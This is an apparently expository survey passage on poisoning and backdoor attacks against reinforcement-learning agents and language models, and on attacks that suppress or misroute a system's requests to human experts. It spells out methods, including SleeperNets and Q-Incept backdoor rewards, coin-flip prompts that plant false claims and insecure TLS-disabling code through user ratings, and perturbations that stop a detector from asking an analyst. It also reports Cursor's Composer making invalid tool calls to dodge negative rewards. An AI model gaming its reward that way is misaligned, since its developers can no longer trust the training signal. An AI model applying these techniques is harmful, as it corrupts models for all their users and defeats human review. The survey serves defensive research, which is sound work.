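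Errors in the features matter most. In a separate experiment on small artificial environments, adding noise to the reward weights rarely changed the sign of ε* when ε* was more than 0.1 from zero. Closer to zero, accuracy fell to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even a little noise in the features often did. A designer using learned features therefore can't put much trust in a small negative gap.

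### Damaging a deep learner without inside knowledge

An attacker has an easier task if it doesn't need the agent to learn a particular policy. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tests attacks on agents that learn with neural networks. The attacker sees each state, action and reward, but doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. It has too little memory or computing power to learn from past steps, and wants only to make the agent perform badly.

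The attacker begins by generating a random policy, then uses it in one of two ways.

- In an action evasion attack, it subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the random policy's. The agent learns to avoid those actions. In a maze, one of them will probably be the correct turn at some crucial junction.
- In an action inducing attack, it subtracts the amount whenever the agent's action is far from the random policy's, so the agent learns to behave randomly. This suits an open space with many routes to the exit, where avoiding one direction at each point would only cause a detour.

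Both attacks need to change only a few rewards once the agent has learned to avoid the penalty. Xu and colleagues tested them in eight environments against six learning algorithms, with limits on the number of false rewards and the total change per episode. As a baseline, they changed rewards at random times.

The table shows results for Hopper, the one-legged robot, with two widely used algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3,502 and SAC scored 3,496. Each figure is the score of the agent's best policy at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. The column headings show the share of steps that the attacker could corrupt.

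| Algorithm and attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

Action evasion ruined both agents' performance when it corrupted 2% of steps, but no attack had much effect at 0.1%. The inducing attack appears to get weaker as corruption rises from 1% to 2%, but its results varied so much between runs that this may be chance.

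The choice of attack matters when testing a defence. Earlier researchers had tested a robust learner by flipping the sign of every reward. When limited to 1% of steps, that attack left TD3 scoring 3,157 on Hopper, while action evasion left it scoring 159. Xu and colleagues found that their own attacks also failed in a few cases, such as against one version of deep Q-learning on LunarLander. They suspect that this agent didn't learn efficiently enough to respond to the penalties as expected.

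These results are consistent with the theorem on linear environments, which concerns whether an attacker can impose one chosen policy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't do this. An environment could prevent an attacker from making a robot run backwards but still let the attacker make it fall over.

The false rewards were also large. On Hopper, each change was 25, although even a very good run earns only about 4 per step. In MountainCar, every genuine step has a reward of −1, and the attack lowered it by 2.5. A simple check for rewards that the environment can't produce would have caught all of these changes.

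### Backdoors

An agent with a backdoor performs its task normally until it observes a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a camera image, and then takes an action that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker wants the trigger to work reliably and the agent to otherwise perform as well as an untampered one, because people are likely to notice an agent that performs badly before they put it to use.

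To plant a backdoor, the attacker inserts the trigger into a small share of the agent's training observations and changes the rewards at those steps. TrojDRL, an early attack, gave a reward of 1 if the agent took the target action when the trigger was present, and −1 if it took any other. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that fixed rewards like these, however large, can fail to make the agent obey the trigger or can harm its normal performance. In one of the paper's examples, disobeying the trigger leads to later rewards that outweigh the bonus if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. In another, the bonus makes a slow route to the goal more rewarding than a fast one, so the agent performs worse at its normal task.

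Their own attack adjusts the false reward to the agent's situation. The attacker waits for an episode to end, then edits the record before the agent learns from it. At a triggered step, the false reward is

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × (the value of the next state).

Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the reward cancels the effect of future rewards on the agent's choice. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the target action leads to a state worth 10, and another action leads to one worth 20. The false rewards are 1 − 9 = −8 and 0 − 18 = −18. Adding the discounted future value gives totals of 1 and 0, so the target action appears better even though it leads to a worse state. The attacker also corrects the reward at the preceding step so that the trigger doesn't affect the value of normal states. Rathbun and colleagues proved that an agent that learns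 the best policy for the altered training data always takes the target action when the trigger is present and behaves optimally when it is absent. In practice, the attacker has to estimate the state values from the recorded episodes.

As the example shows, the false rewards can be much larger than any genuine one. Many learning programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which would turn both −8 and −18 into the same number.

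*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) proves that limiting rewards to a fixed range can make a backdoor attack impossible. In its example, an agent has two choices. One earns nothing immediately but 1 on every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor, or 9 if γ = 0.9. The other is the attacker's target action, which ends the episode with no reward. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can make the target action worth at most 1 and can't reduce the alternative below 9. The backdoor fails whenever γ is above 0.5. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often in training, as some versions of TrojDRL do, doesn't help the attacker, because the action still leads to no later reward.

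The attacker can overcome this by also falsifying the recorded action. It finds a step at which the agent did something that turned out well, inserts the trigger, and changes the record to show that the agent took the target action. In the example, the target action now seems to earn 1 immediately and then lead to the same 9 as the good action, for a total of 10. The agent learns to expect a good outcome from an action it never took. Rathbun and colleagues call this inception. Their practical version, Q-Incept, trains its own Q-network to find suitable steps.

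The table compares the three attacks in seven environments by how often the trained agent responded to the trigger as the attacker intended. Each attack kept its false rewards within the range of genuine rewards seen up to that point.

| Environment | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
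| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11% | 14% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93% | 0% | 6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 62% | 2% | 1% |

Breakout was easy to attack with any method, probably because the target action was to stand still, and doing so for a few steps rarely matters. In Frogger, one wrong move can end the game, so an attacker limited to ordinary rewards can't easily make that move look attractive. Highway Merge was the most resistant. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker can't penalise disobedience, and a crash ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might be able to build environments this way deliberately.

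Changing the recorded actions was essential to Q-Incept, whose success rate in CAGE-2 stayed below 5% without that step. The attack had some effect on normal performance. When no trigger was present in Pacman, agents poisoned by Q-Incept scored 13% less than those poisoned by TrojDRL.

A check for impossible rewards detects SleeperNets and TrojDRL at full strength. In Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, the false rewards from these attacks ranged from −5 to 6. The same check can't detect Q-Incept. Rathbun and colleagues also tested a defence that filters unusual patterns out of the agent's observations. It cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while preserving the agent's performance. An attacker who knew about the defence then ran the same filter, saw what it left of the trigger, and trained the agent to respond to that. No setting of the filter then both stopped the attack and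 left the agent able to do its job.

All these backdoor attacks need access to the system that trains the agent, which is much more access than a dishonest user giving false ratings would have. Q-Incept leaves evidence that the other two don't, because it puts actions the agent never took into the training records. Comparing those records with a separate log of the agent's actions would reveal the changes, unless the attacker could edit that log too.

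## Poisoning a language model through user ratings

Some language models learn partly from their users' ratings, so anyone with an account can supply part of the reward. An update poisoned by malicious ratings changes the model for everyone who uses the next version, whereas prompt injection usually affects only the task in which the agent reads the planted text.

### How a click becomes a reward

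OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model and trains it to imitate ideal responses written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, OpenAI scores the response using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

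Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published more detail. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

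0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than 25% of the time.

Under this rule, a fairly small group of dishonest users could change what the model suggests. Suppose genuine users accept an insecure line of code 20% of the time, so the model learns not to show it. If a share q of the people who see it are attackers who always accept, the overall acceptance rate is q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes 25% when q exceeds 6.25%. If genuine users accepted the line only 5% of the time, attackers would need to make up about 21% of the people who see it. The model must also still show the line occasionally, because attackers can accept only what they are shown.

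Tab's real reward is more complicated because it accounts for the size of each suggestion and for possible later suggestions. In September 2025, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

By March 2026, Cursor was training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the new training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

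Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. No attacker was involved, but the episode is evidence that live rewards can change an agent's behaviour in ways its developers didn't intend.

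Some products collect ratings without training on them directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that their method was unusual and that most other providers used fixed datasets or paid raters. When GitHub tries out new models for its Copilot assistant, it tracks how often programmers accept or hide suggestions to help it choose between models it has already trained.

OpenAI's and Cursor's accounts don't describe any screening for malicious ratings. An attacker's ratings also make up a larger share of the total when fewer genuine users rate responses, and the design of feedback tools may discourage them from doing so. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study carried out with eBay, found that the tools in current products are often hard to discover and use unclear terms.

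### Tay and GPT-4o

Two well-known incidents resemble reward poisoning, but neither is a clear example of it.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft designed it to learn from its conversations. Some users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, but it is unclear whether the attackers corrupted anything Tay had learned. Many of the offensive tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat what they typed. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWEEK that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Tay also produced some offensive answers without such a request, including a denial of the Holocaust. These may have resulted from learning, but the attackers acted through the text of their messages, and no public account describes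 them falsifying a reward.

In the GPT-4o incident, user ratings fed into training, but there was no attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

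The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. As far as anyone knows, the ratings were honest reports of what people liked at that moment. The ratings may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

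The incident is still relevant to poisoning because the update passed OpenAI's tests. Before release, the company tried it on a small number of users and measured the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a trial can't reveal that the ratings are a poor guide, since it relies on the same signal as the training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. Attackers who rated responses during both training and a trial could exploit the same weakness.

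### Getting the model to write the false reply

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether a malicious user could plant false claims or insecure code in a language model by rating its replies. The attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes the replies. In earlier studies of poisoned ratings, the attacker could typically write the replies as well.

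Suppose the attacker wants the model to say that a fictional animal called a "wag" exists. The model doesn't normally say this, so the attacker has no such reply to reward. To get one, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and say that a wag is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker gives the first reply a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down.

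Hillel and colleagues set out three conditions for an effective prompt.

1. It must resemble the question that the attacker expects other people to ask, so that what the model learns carries over to that question.
2. It must make the model give the false reply reasonably often.
3. It must not make the model give the false reply every time.

The third condition is needed because training on a thumbs-up raises the probability of the reply that received it. If the attacker simply ordered the model to say that wags exist, that reply would already be certain, and training couldn't make it more likely.

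In a simple model with two possible replies, let p be the probability of the false one. The model gives each reply a score and turns the scores into probabilities using the standard softmax formula. A thumbs-up for the false reply then raises its score in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker gets to rate this reply only a fraction p of the time, so the average effect per prompt is proportional to

p(1 − p).

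This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A prompt that produces the false reply half the time is therefore about 25 times as effective as one that almost always or almost never produces it. Jun and colleagues' bandit attacker had to wait for the learner to explore, whereas this attacker can use the prompt to make the model explore.

To train on the ratings, Hillel and colleagues mainly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For a reply y to a prompt x, it compares the current model's probability π(y|x) with that of a frozen copy from before the update:

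r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

It then minimises the average of

1 − σ(fβ(r − z₀)),

where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy. The setting β was 0.1. If z₀ is 0, a reply with a thumbs-up starts with a loss of 0.5, and making the reply ten times as likely lowers the loss to 0.44. The formula takes no account of whether the reply is true or why the user liked it.

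Models followed the coin-flip instruction fairly well. GPT-5 gave the attacker's sentence 43% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B gave it 47%. Zephyr-7B, an older model, included it in 68% of replies, sometimes with extra text. Hillel and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 followed the instruction but did not try to poison it.

### Multiple-choice results and free answers

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated replies on many subjects.

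They then gave the model pairs of statements about the fictional animals and asked which was correct. Before the attack, it chose the false claim in 5% of trials. The coin-flip prompt raised this to 51%, and adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the prompt raised it to 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so the first attack removed the model's preference for the truth and the second gave it a moderate preference for the false claim.

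Fake financial news was easier to plant. One false headline reported a 9% fall in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. Before poisoning, the model chose such claims 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones, it chose them 73% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. They suggest that all the poisoned examples push the model in the same direction, while most clean examples are unrelated to the planted claim. In the film example, genuine ratings of film A dilute the false ones because they concern the same film, but a genuine rating of a recipe does little to correct a claim about share prices. The attack might have been weaker if the clean data had included many people asking about the S&P 500 and rejecting the false headline.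 The tests also stopped at 10,000 clean examples, far fewer than a large company could collect.

The attack barely changed the model's general ability, as measured by TinyMMLU, a short test of academic knowledge. A developer who checks each update only with general benchmarks, as Cursor does with coding tests, could therefore miss a planted claim.

The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The table shows results when 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) is another common training method, which learns from pairs of replies in which a user preferred one.

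| Planted content | Training | False option chosen | False content in free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional animals | KTO | 65% | Little or none |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 81% | Little or none |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Fictional animals | DPO | 11% | 5% |

For the fictional animals and the fake news, the model went back to its original answers when it had no options to choose from, even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples in 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. An attacker would find it difficult to supply half of all the ratings on a popular service.

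Hillel and colleagues also tested a more powerful attacker, who could put the false answers directly into the training data as replies to the plain question. The model then gave them in 93% of free answers, so KTO can plant a claim that appears in ordinary conversation. The ratings attack probably fell short because the model learned to make the claim after a coin-flip prompt, and this only partly carried over to the plain question.

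Insecure code is the exception and may be the most serious result. The attacker taught the model to write code that turns off the check that a program is connected to the genuine server, which could let someone intercept the data. The model could already write this code, so training only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues think it is harder to replace something the model has learned with a new claim.

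DPO had a far smaller effect than KTO, although the paper calls the two effects "comparable". It is unclear whether the reported 11% is the final rate or the increase from the original 5%. Even an increase of 11 points would give only 16%, compared with 65% under KTO. The strength of the attack therefore depends heavily on the training method, although both methods are vulnerable to some extent.

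The experiments also simplify the attacker's task. A script assembled the poisoned ratings, whereas a real user would have to produce them one conversation at a time without attracting attention. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and commercial services may have safeguards that open models lack.

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. One possible defence is to discard ratings for prompts that dictate the reply. A simple filter for coin flips might not be enough, because the attack also worked with other wordings, such as asking the model to pick a random bit. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for less obvious ways to vary the replies.

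Finally, they trained each model once on a fixed set of ratings. The attack could be stronger or weaker against a product that updates its model every few hours. Once the model sometimes makes the false claim without a coin flip, the attacker can ask the plain question and reward the false answer directly, so the claim no longer has to carry over from the coin-flip prompts. But genuine users would also see the false answer and could reject it. The attacker could examine each new version and adjust, which would make the attack learner-aware.

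### A proven limit on a learner-aware attack

Corruption-robust bandit algorithms have guarantees against false rewards, but they only have to estimate one average per arm. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general method for proving a limit, called a certificate, on the damage that a learner-aware attacker can do. Earlier certificates covered attackers who corrupt a dataset once, before training begins.

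The learner updates its parameters θ after each new data point z by a fixed rule, θ′ = F(θ, z). With probability ε, the attacker chooses the data point from a permitted set. Otherwise, a genuine user supplies it. The attacker sees everything that has happened so far.

Bose and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process. The state is the learner's current parameters, the action is the attacker's false data point, and the update rule determines the next state. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of a loss ℓ(θ), such as the learner's error. Zhang and colleagues had similarly included the victim's Q-table in the attacker's state.

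Finding the best attack is usually too hard, but finding an upper limit can be easier. Choose any function λ that assigns a number to each setting of the parameters. The attacker's long-run average loss is then at most the largest value, over all θ and all permitted z, of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

where E[λ(θ′)] is the expected value of λ after the next update.

The last two terms are the expected change in λ. If λ stays within fixed bounds, its rises and falls cancel out over a long run, so adding them to the loss doesn't affect the long-run average. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, which gives the bound. In optimisation, this is called a dual bound, because it replaces a search for the best attack with a search for the λ that gives the lowest bound. Setting λ to 0 everywhere gives a correct but useless bound, the worst loss that any parameters could produce.

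Estimating an average is a simple example. The numbers here are illustrative. A system tracks the average of its users' ratings, on a scale where the true average is 0 and genuine ratings have a standard deviation of 1. After each rating, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the new value:

θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z.

One rating in 20 comes from an attacker, who must stay within 3 of the true average. The loss is the squared error, θ².

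Take λ(θ) = Aθ² for some number A. The attacker does most damage with a rating of 3 or −3, and by symmetry we can take 3. The expression to maximise is then

(1 − 0.19A)θ² + 0.027Aθ + 0.014A.

If A is greater than about 5.3, the first term is negative, so the expression has a maximum:

(0.027A)² / (4(0.19A − 1)) + 0.014A.

This bound is lowest at A ≈ 6.6, where it equals 0.124. No attacker who follows these rules can push the long-run average squared error above that, however closely they watch the estimate.

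| Attacker's ratings | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.053 |
| Always 3 | 0.095 |
| 3 when the estimate is positive, −3 when it is negative | About 0.11 |
| Certificate for any attack | 0.124 |

The learner-aware attack in the third row does more damage than the fixed one because it reinforces whatever error the estimate already has. The certificate is only slightly higher than this damage, so it is a useful limit in this case. A designer can also use the certificate to choose the learning rate. Moving the estimate by a hundredth of the difference each time, instead of a tenth, lowers the certificate to 0.035, but the estimate then takes longer to reflect a real change in opinion.

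Bose and colleagues propose a different defence, which adds random noise to each update. They report that it greatly reduced the error in a simulated task with 20 dimensions. But noise can't help against the best possible attacker in this setting. An attacker who sees the whole process can work out what the estimate would be without the noise and attack that, so the squared error is the same as before plus the variance of the noise. The reported improvement therefore probably depends on the attacker used in the simulation.

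They also derive certificates for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. These learners have two important settings, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a pull that keeps the weights small. Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimise

ordinary loss + κ × certificate,

where a larger κ gives more weight to security. They average this over related datasets, because an online learner's designer doesn't know in advance what data it will receive. In tests on three sets of images, with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, none of their simulated attacks exceeded the certificate.

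Bose and colleagues last tested their method on reward learning. Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then use its predictions as rewards for a language model. The test used HelpSteer, a public dataset that scores replies from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The researchers used BERT, an older language model, to convert each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 30 dimensions. They then trained a linear model to predict the scores from these numbers. With badly chosen settings, the linear model was vulnerable to simulated attacks and had a high certificate. The settings their method chose produced lower certificates.

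This is much simpler than the reward models behind current chatbots. Computing a certificate requires finding the maximum over every possible setting of the parameters, which Bose and colleagues can do for averages and linear classifiers. They leave deep networks to future work. A certificate for the reward model would also not cover the next stage, in which a language model trains on the predicted rewards and may exploit small errors in them.

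Choosing a realistic ε would also be hard. In the fake news experiment, the attacker supplied about 1% of all the examples but probably almost all of those about the planted headlines. When few genuine users rate a narrow subject, the relevant share is the attacker's share of ratings on that subject, which could be far higher than the attacker's overall share. In the averaging example, raising the attacker's share from one rating in 20 to one in two increases the certificate from 0.124 to about 2.5.

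## Attacks on the decision to ask a human

People can guide an agent while it works as well as rating it afterwards. An attacker can interfere with this guidance channel at four points:

- the trigger, which is the agent's rule for deciding when to ask
- the question, including any information that goes with it
- the choice of whom to ask
- the answer

A dishonest adviser corrupts the answer. At the other three points, an attacker can do damage even if every adviser is honest and competent.

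### Too few requests or too many

The simplest trigger is an uncertainty threshold. Suppose a phishing detector estimates the probability that a web page is harmless, and passes the page to an analyst unless it is at least 90% sure either way. The numbers here are illustrative. Networks like this usually compute a score s and convert it into a probability p, where

s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 0 means 50%, and the detector acts without an analyst if the score is above 2.20 or below −2.20.

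For example, the detector might wrongly give a malicious page a 70% probability of being harmless. The page's score is 0.85, so it goes to an analyst, who would probably recognise it as malicious. To suppress the request for review, the attacker has to raise the score by 1.35. The detector's predicted label stays the same, so a check for altered labels would find nothing.

The threshold still offers some protection. If the detector assigns a malicious page a 70% probability of being malicious, a shift of 0.85 is enough to change the predicted label, but the page then falls in the uncertain range and goes to an analyst. The attacker needs a shift of 3.04 to get the page accepted automatically.

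An attacker can also create needless requests. A harmless page with a probability of 97% has a score of 3.48, and lowering that score by 1.28 sends the page to an analyst. Suppose 50 pages a day are genuinely uncertain, the analysts can check 100, and an attacker adds 400 more to the queue. If the analysts pick pages at random, they reach only about 11 of the 50 uncertain ones, so the attacker suppresses most of the real requests without altering them.

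The detector's owner might respond by lowering the threshold to 80% so that fewer pages reach the queue. That makes direct suppression easier, because the malicious page from the first example then needs a shift of only 0.54.

Random checks are harder to manipulate, because nothing on the page affects the draw. If analysts also check a random 2% of the pages that the detector is sure about, and 100 malicious pages get past the threshold, the analysts have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them. This helps reveal a campaign, but any single page still has a 98% chance of getting through.

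### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold does not depend on how good the helper is. In learning to defer, a system uses past cases to learn when a person is more likely than the model to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives content moderation and reading chest X-rays as examples. Its system has a classifier, which predicts a label, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert handles the case. The loss for a case is 1 if the classifier or expert handling it is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

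They proved that the best rejector defers whenever

the probability of the likeliest label ≤ the probability that the expert is right.

The 90% threshold fits an expert who is right 90% of the time on every type of case. A learned rejector can do better, but it also gives the attacker a second estimate to distort, the expert's accuracy. If the model is 70% sure and the expert is right 90% of the time, the attacker can prevent the request for help by making the case look like a type on which the expert is right only 65% of the time.

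Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's outputs as one more label. Attackers already know how to push an image towards or away from a chosen label, so they can use the same methods on the decision to ask a human.

Training the classifier and rejector together lets the classifier specialize in cases that the expert handles badly. This is a good use of a small model, but it could make suppression more harmful, because the classifier never learned to handle the cases that no longer reach the expert.

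### Sending cases to the wrong expert

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks on systems with several experts. "Two-stage" means that the model and the experts are fixed before the rejector is trained. The rejector r gives every candidate a score for each case x and sends the case to the one with the highest score. Number the model 0 and the experts 1 to J. The deferral loss is

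Σⱼ cⱼ · 1[r(x) = j],

which is simply the cost cⱼ of whichever candidate the rejector picks. In a classification task, the model costs 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. An expert costs the same plus a consultation fee.

Suppose the model and expert B would get a case wrong and expert A would get it right. If an error adds 1 to the loss and consulting either expert adds 0.05, the loss is 1 for the model, 0.05 for A and 1.05 for B, so the rejector should pick A.

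In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the case to go to anyone who will handle it badly. They look for a small change to the input that maximises

Σⱼ τⱼ · Φ(r, x′, j),

where x′ is the altered input and Φ is a smooth loss that grows as candidate j's score falls behind the others. The weight τⱼ is the total cost of all the other candidates. In the example, the weights are 1.10 for the model, 2.05 for A and 1.05 for B, so the search mainly pushes down A's score.

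In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one candidate t and makes Φ(r, x′, t) as small as possible, which raises t's score. Montreuil and colleagues suggest a financial motive, in which a specialist who charges per case could share the extra income with the attacker. The targeted attacker needs only the rejector, while the untargeted attacker also has to know the right answer and how each expert would respond, because the weights depend on them.

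They tested both attacks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, using three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its assigned categories and guessed at random on the rest. Expert 1 had 58 categories, expert 2 had 47 and expert 3 had 5. The attacker changed only the copy of the photograph that the rejector saw, so any loss of accuracy came from sending cases to the wrong place.

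The table gives the accuracy of the whole system with a standard rejector and with SARD, the researchers' defence. The last column gives the chosen candidate's accuracy when it handles every case.

| Attack | Standard rejector | SARD | Chosen candidate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% | |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% | |
| Steer to the model | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Steer to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
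| Steer to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Steer to expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

When the attacker steered cases to the model, expert 1 or expert 2, the system with the standard rejector was almost exactly as accurate as that candidate alone, which suggests that the attacker controlled nearly every decision. The damage from a targeted attack therefore depends mostly on how inaccurate the worst candidate is, and a system's owner could reduce it by removing very weak experts.

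Steering cases to the model amounts to suppressing every request for help. It lowered performance by 11.7 points, which erased the whole benefit of having experts. The other attacks here did more harm, because the model was the best single candidate. Suppression would do far more harm in a system that relies on people for the cases its model can't handle.

The experiment reveals little about needless requests, because consulting an expert carried no penalty on CIFAR-100. Asking about a photograph that the model would have got right did no harm as long as the expert was right too. The simulated experts also never got tired or fell behind. But they never noticed anything odd either, whereas an animal specialist who suddenly received hundreds of photographs of lorries might report a fault. More realistic tests are possible, since Mozannar and Sontag had already run experiments with experts based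 on real people's labels for similar photographs.

### Training the rejector to resist

SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral) adds a penalty to the rejector's training. For each candidate, it searches for the small input change that most alters the gaps between that candidate's score and the other candidates' scores. The penalty is proportional to how much those gaps change, so the rejector learns scores that small input changes barely affect. SA-Reg does something similar for controllers.

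Montreuil and colleagues proved that a rejector which nearly minimises a closely related training loss also comes close to the best achievable deferral loss under attack. The proof assumes that the main model is nearly as good as it can be and that the networks are flexible enough. The result shows that minimising this training loss is a sensible aim, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular rejector will withstand an attack.

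With four candidates and 40 search steps for each, the searches raise the computation for one pass through the data to 161 times that of standard training. SARD also made three times as many passes on CIFAR-100, so its training there took about 480 times as much computation in total. This was feasible because the rejector was a very small network.

SARD greatly reduced the damage, but the results look less good beside a system that never asks anyone. The attacker could not touch the model's own input, so the model alone would have scored 61.0% under every attack. SARD scored 49.8% under the untargeted attack, which is worse than having no experts at all. If a random share of cases is under untargeted attack, the best choice depends on that share:

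- below about 15%, the standard rejector has the highest average accuracy
- between about 15% and 35%, SARD does
- above about 35%, it is better never to ask

The last option would look worse against an attacker who could also mislead the model directly.

SARD did better on the other two tasks. In Pascal VOC, a system finds and labels the objects in a photograph, and is scored by mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. One expert specialised in animals and the other in vehicles. The untargeted attack cut the standard system's score from 44.4 to 9.7, and steering every case to one expert cut it to 17.4 or 20.4, depending on the expert. SARD scored 43.9 without an attack and between 39.0 and 39.7 under the three attacks. The model alone scored 39.5, so SARD kept most of the benefit of asking an expert in normal use and did about as well as the model alone when attacked.

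The third task was predicting house prices in California, with experts for different regions. The standard system's typical error rose from 0.17 to 0.41 under the worst attack, while SARD's never rose above 0.18. The model's own error was 0.27, so with SARD it was worth consulting the experts even under attack. The right expert depended on latitude, which may have been harder to disguise with small changes than the contents of a photograph.

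All these attacks used projected gradient descent, the same repeated small-step search that SARD used in training. The attacker was white-box and could target the defended rejector's scores, but the experiments included no attack designed to exploit SARD's weak points. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences which had passed this kind of test often failed against attacks designed for them.

The results also suggest that the search did not find the worst attacks. An untargeted attacker can send every case to expert 3, so the best untargeted attack must do at least as much damage as the attack that targets expert 3. But against the standard rejector, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 17.2%, while the targeted one reduced it to 13.4%. A stronger search might also push SARD's accuracy below 49.8%.

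### When one network predicts and defers

A one-stage system trains the model and the rejector together, so one altered input can change both the prediction and the decision to ask. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways an attack can do harm: by causing a wrong prediction, by blocking a request to a human that would have helped, or by causing a needless request.

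They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photograph, and on DermaMNIST, which has seven categories of skin image. Both systems had three simulated experts. The targeted attack picked its target at random from all the labels and experts.

| Task | System | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
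| DermaMNIST | Standard | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| DermaMNIST | Defended | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |

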